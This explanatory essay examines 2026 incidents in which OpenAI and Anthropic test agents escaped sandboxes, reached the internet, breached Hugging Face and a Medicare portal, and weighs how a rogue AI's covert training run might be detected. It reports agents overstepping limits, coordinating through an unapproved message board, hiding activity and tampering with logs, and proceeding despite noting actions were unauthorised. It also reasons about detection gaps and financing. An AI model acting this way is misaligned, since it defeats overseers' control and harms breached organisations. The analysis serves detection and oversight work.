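An OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got past the restrictions on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the Australian government did not hear about it for 84 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date when OpenAI discovered this. OpenAI told the government 30 days later, by email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, reports that staff read the email the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence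 agency, on 15 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

The government's systems had missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Of the outside organisations whose response is known, only Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own. The other discoveries came from two reviews in which developers read stored records of what their models had done. The Hugging Face attack prompted both reviews. A developer would have no such records of a rogue AI running on machines it had rented itself.

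### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. The agents' sandboxes got their software packages from a server inside the company. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file, and others began to do the same. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

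On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the security test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day, after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights, responders took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

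The server was shut down forty days after the team's observation in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

OpenAI owned the machines, ran the models and kept logs of their reasoning, so it had far more information than a cloud provider or landlord would have about a covert customer. An alarm still took weeks to reach someone who understood it and had the authority to stop the work. A cloud provider whose software flagged a strange training job would also need to get the alert to such a person, but it would have less evidence and would risk losing a paying customer.

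Stopping the model also took time. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. On 29 July they found one more version still in use, with little traffic.

### Delays measured against a 100-day run

A 100-day training run would have been less than 5% complete if the owner of the machines had noticed it in the time Hugging Face took to notice its intruders. It would have been just over half complete after the 54 days OpenAI needed in the Medicare case, and nearly or entirely finished after the delay for Anthropic's earliest incidents. An operator caught halfway would keep any version of the model it had already saved elsewhere.

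This comparison is probably too gloomy for a run on stolen machines. The agents were in the Medicare portal briefly, as far as anyone has reported, and the malicious package was public for an hour. An observer who missed them at the time had little left to notice. A training run uses the same machines every day, so each day brings a new chance to catch it. Suppose that the owner has a 20% chance of noticing in any given week, independently of the other weeks. Over the 14 weeks of a 100-day run, the chance of noticing at least once is

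1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 96%.

At 5% a week, it would be 51%. Both weekly rates are illustrations, and a blind spot that lasts for weeks would make detection less likely. But the longer cases fit the pattern, since the mining at Alibaba set off alerts in several runs and OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

The machines for a covert training run would also be harder to take unnoticed. Apart from the Alibaba case, none of the reports describes agents diverting AI chips to a job of their own. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets. Even the smallest run in the earlier footprint table needs about 290 H100s for 100 days, and the owner of those chips would probably want to use them for something else.

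Most of these alarms would not go off if the operator paid for its computers. The firewall, Hugging Face's detection and OpenAI's monitoring all reacted to software breaking in or breaking network rules, whereas a cloud provider sees a paying customer's orders and payments and has no break-in to detect. But at $3.39 per chip-hour, renting the H100s for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million a month, and a missed payment could end the run. If the money came from fraud, victims would have a reason to complain and police could trace the payments.

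### Whether rogue agents could gather thousands of chips

In 2024, before any of the incidents above, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied "rogue replication", in which AI agents escape human control, obtain money or computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this. Researchers were divided on whether rogue agents could gain more than 10,000 H100 chips, enough to complete a training run larger than GPT-4's in 100 days.

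Copies of a finished model can run on chips scattered across many providers, but ordinary pretraining needs the chips linked in one place. Agents with 10,000 scattered H100s would therefore have to train a model over the internet, which is slower.

The incidents of 2026 support METR's view on gaining access. In under 13 hours, OpenAI's agents went from running code on part of one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part over seven days, according to a study by METR and the research group Redwood Research, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents shared discoveries through channels that OpenAI had not approved.

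There is much less evidence about whether agents can get money. In the PyPI incident, Claude needed a phone number to open an email account, tried several ways to get the funds for one and failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it. This was one case, and the model had been told it was in a simulation, so it is weak evidence of what a determined agent could earn. But it is the only attempt to raise money that either developer describes in these incidents, and a phone number costs a tiny fraction of a month's rent for a cluster. Neither developer reports an agent renting chips, opening a bank account or setting up a company. Anthropic also says that none of its models copied itself out of the test environment.

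Researchers have become more worried since the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal view published by Planned Obsolescence, suggests that it might be the last such warning. Ilya Sutskever predicted in the weeks after the attack that rogue agents would next try to take over a neocloud.

The incidents may still be a poor guide to agents that try to stay hidden. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. They did hide some of their activity. Hugging Face had to separate decoys from real damage, and the METR and Redwood investigators found attempts to tamper with logs. An agent whose main aim was to avoid discovery might have lasted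 longer than 4.5 days.

### A rogue AI compared with a human firm

A rogue AI would need fewer people than a human firm, so fewer could expose it. Its own copies might refuse to help or report it, but the incidents give little reason to rely on that. One of the three Claude models stopped after concluding that its target was real. Another, Opus 4.7, carried on in all four of its runs after recognising the same thing. One OpenAI agent noted in its reasoning that the action was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead. None of these doubts reached staff at the time, and Anthropic learned about the model that stopped only when it reviewed the records.

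A firm already has directors who can sign leases, a bank account with a history, and staff who can receive a delivery and connect the machines, all of which a rogue AI would need to find. The agents in the incidents didn't need any of this because they used machines that were already installed and somebody else was paying for the power. A rogue AI that wanted its own cluster would need it, and the phone number shows how early an AI can need money and an identity.

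The people it hired would know little, but they might notice that nobody had ever met their employer. That is weak evidence, because many honest companies hire remotely. It would be more useful to a bank or investigator already asking who controlled the company.

A firm's owners may decide against a covert run because they could be fined or imprisoned. Those threats would probably have little effect on a rogue AI, but they could still deter the directors, landlord and technicians it relied on.

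Agents can also reveal themselves by how much they do. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour, and OpenAI's internal server crashed on 4 July because of the volume of traffic. The agents were also not well organised. One group complained that another group's programs were blocking its work and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered. A firm with a manager would probably have avoided this conflict, and so might a rogue AI whose copies shared a single plan.

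The most useful difference for an investigator is that a rogue AI may be a copy of a known model. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and each can search its own records for an escape. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 runs in about a day. But such a search works only if the model stays on the developer's machines or leaves a trace when it gets out. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the intruder was using a model run by a company or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers have no central record of who is running an open-weight model, and OpenAI expects open models to match its agents' abilities soon.
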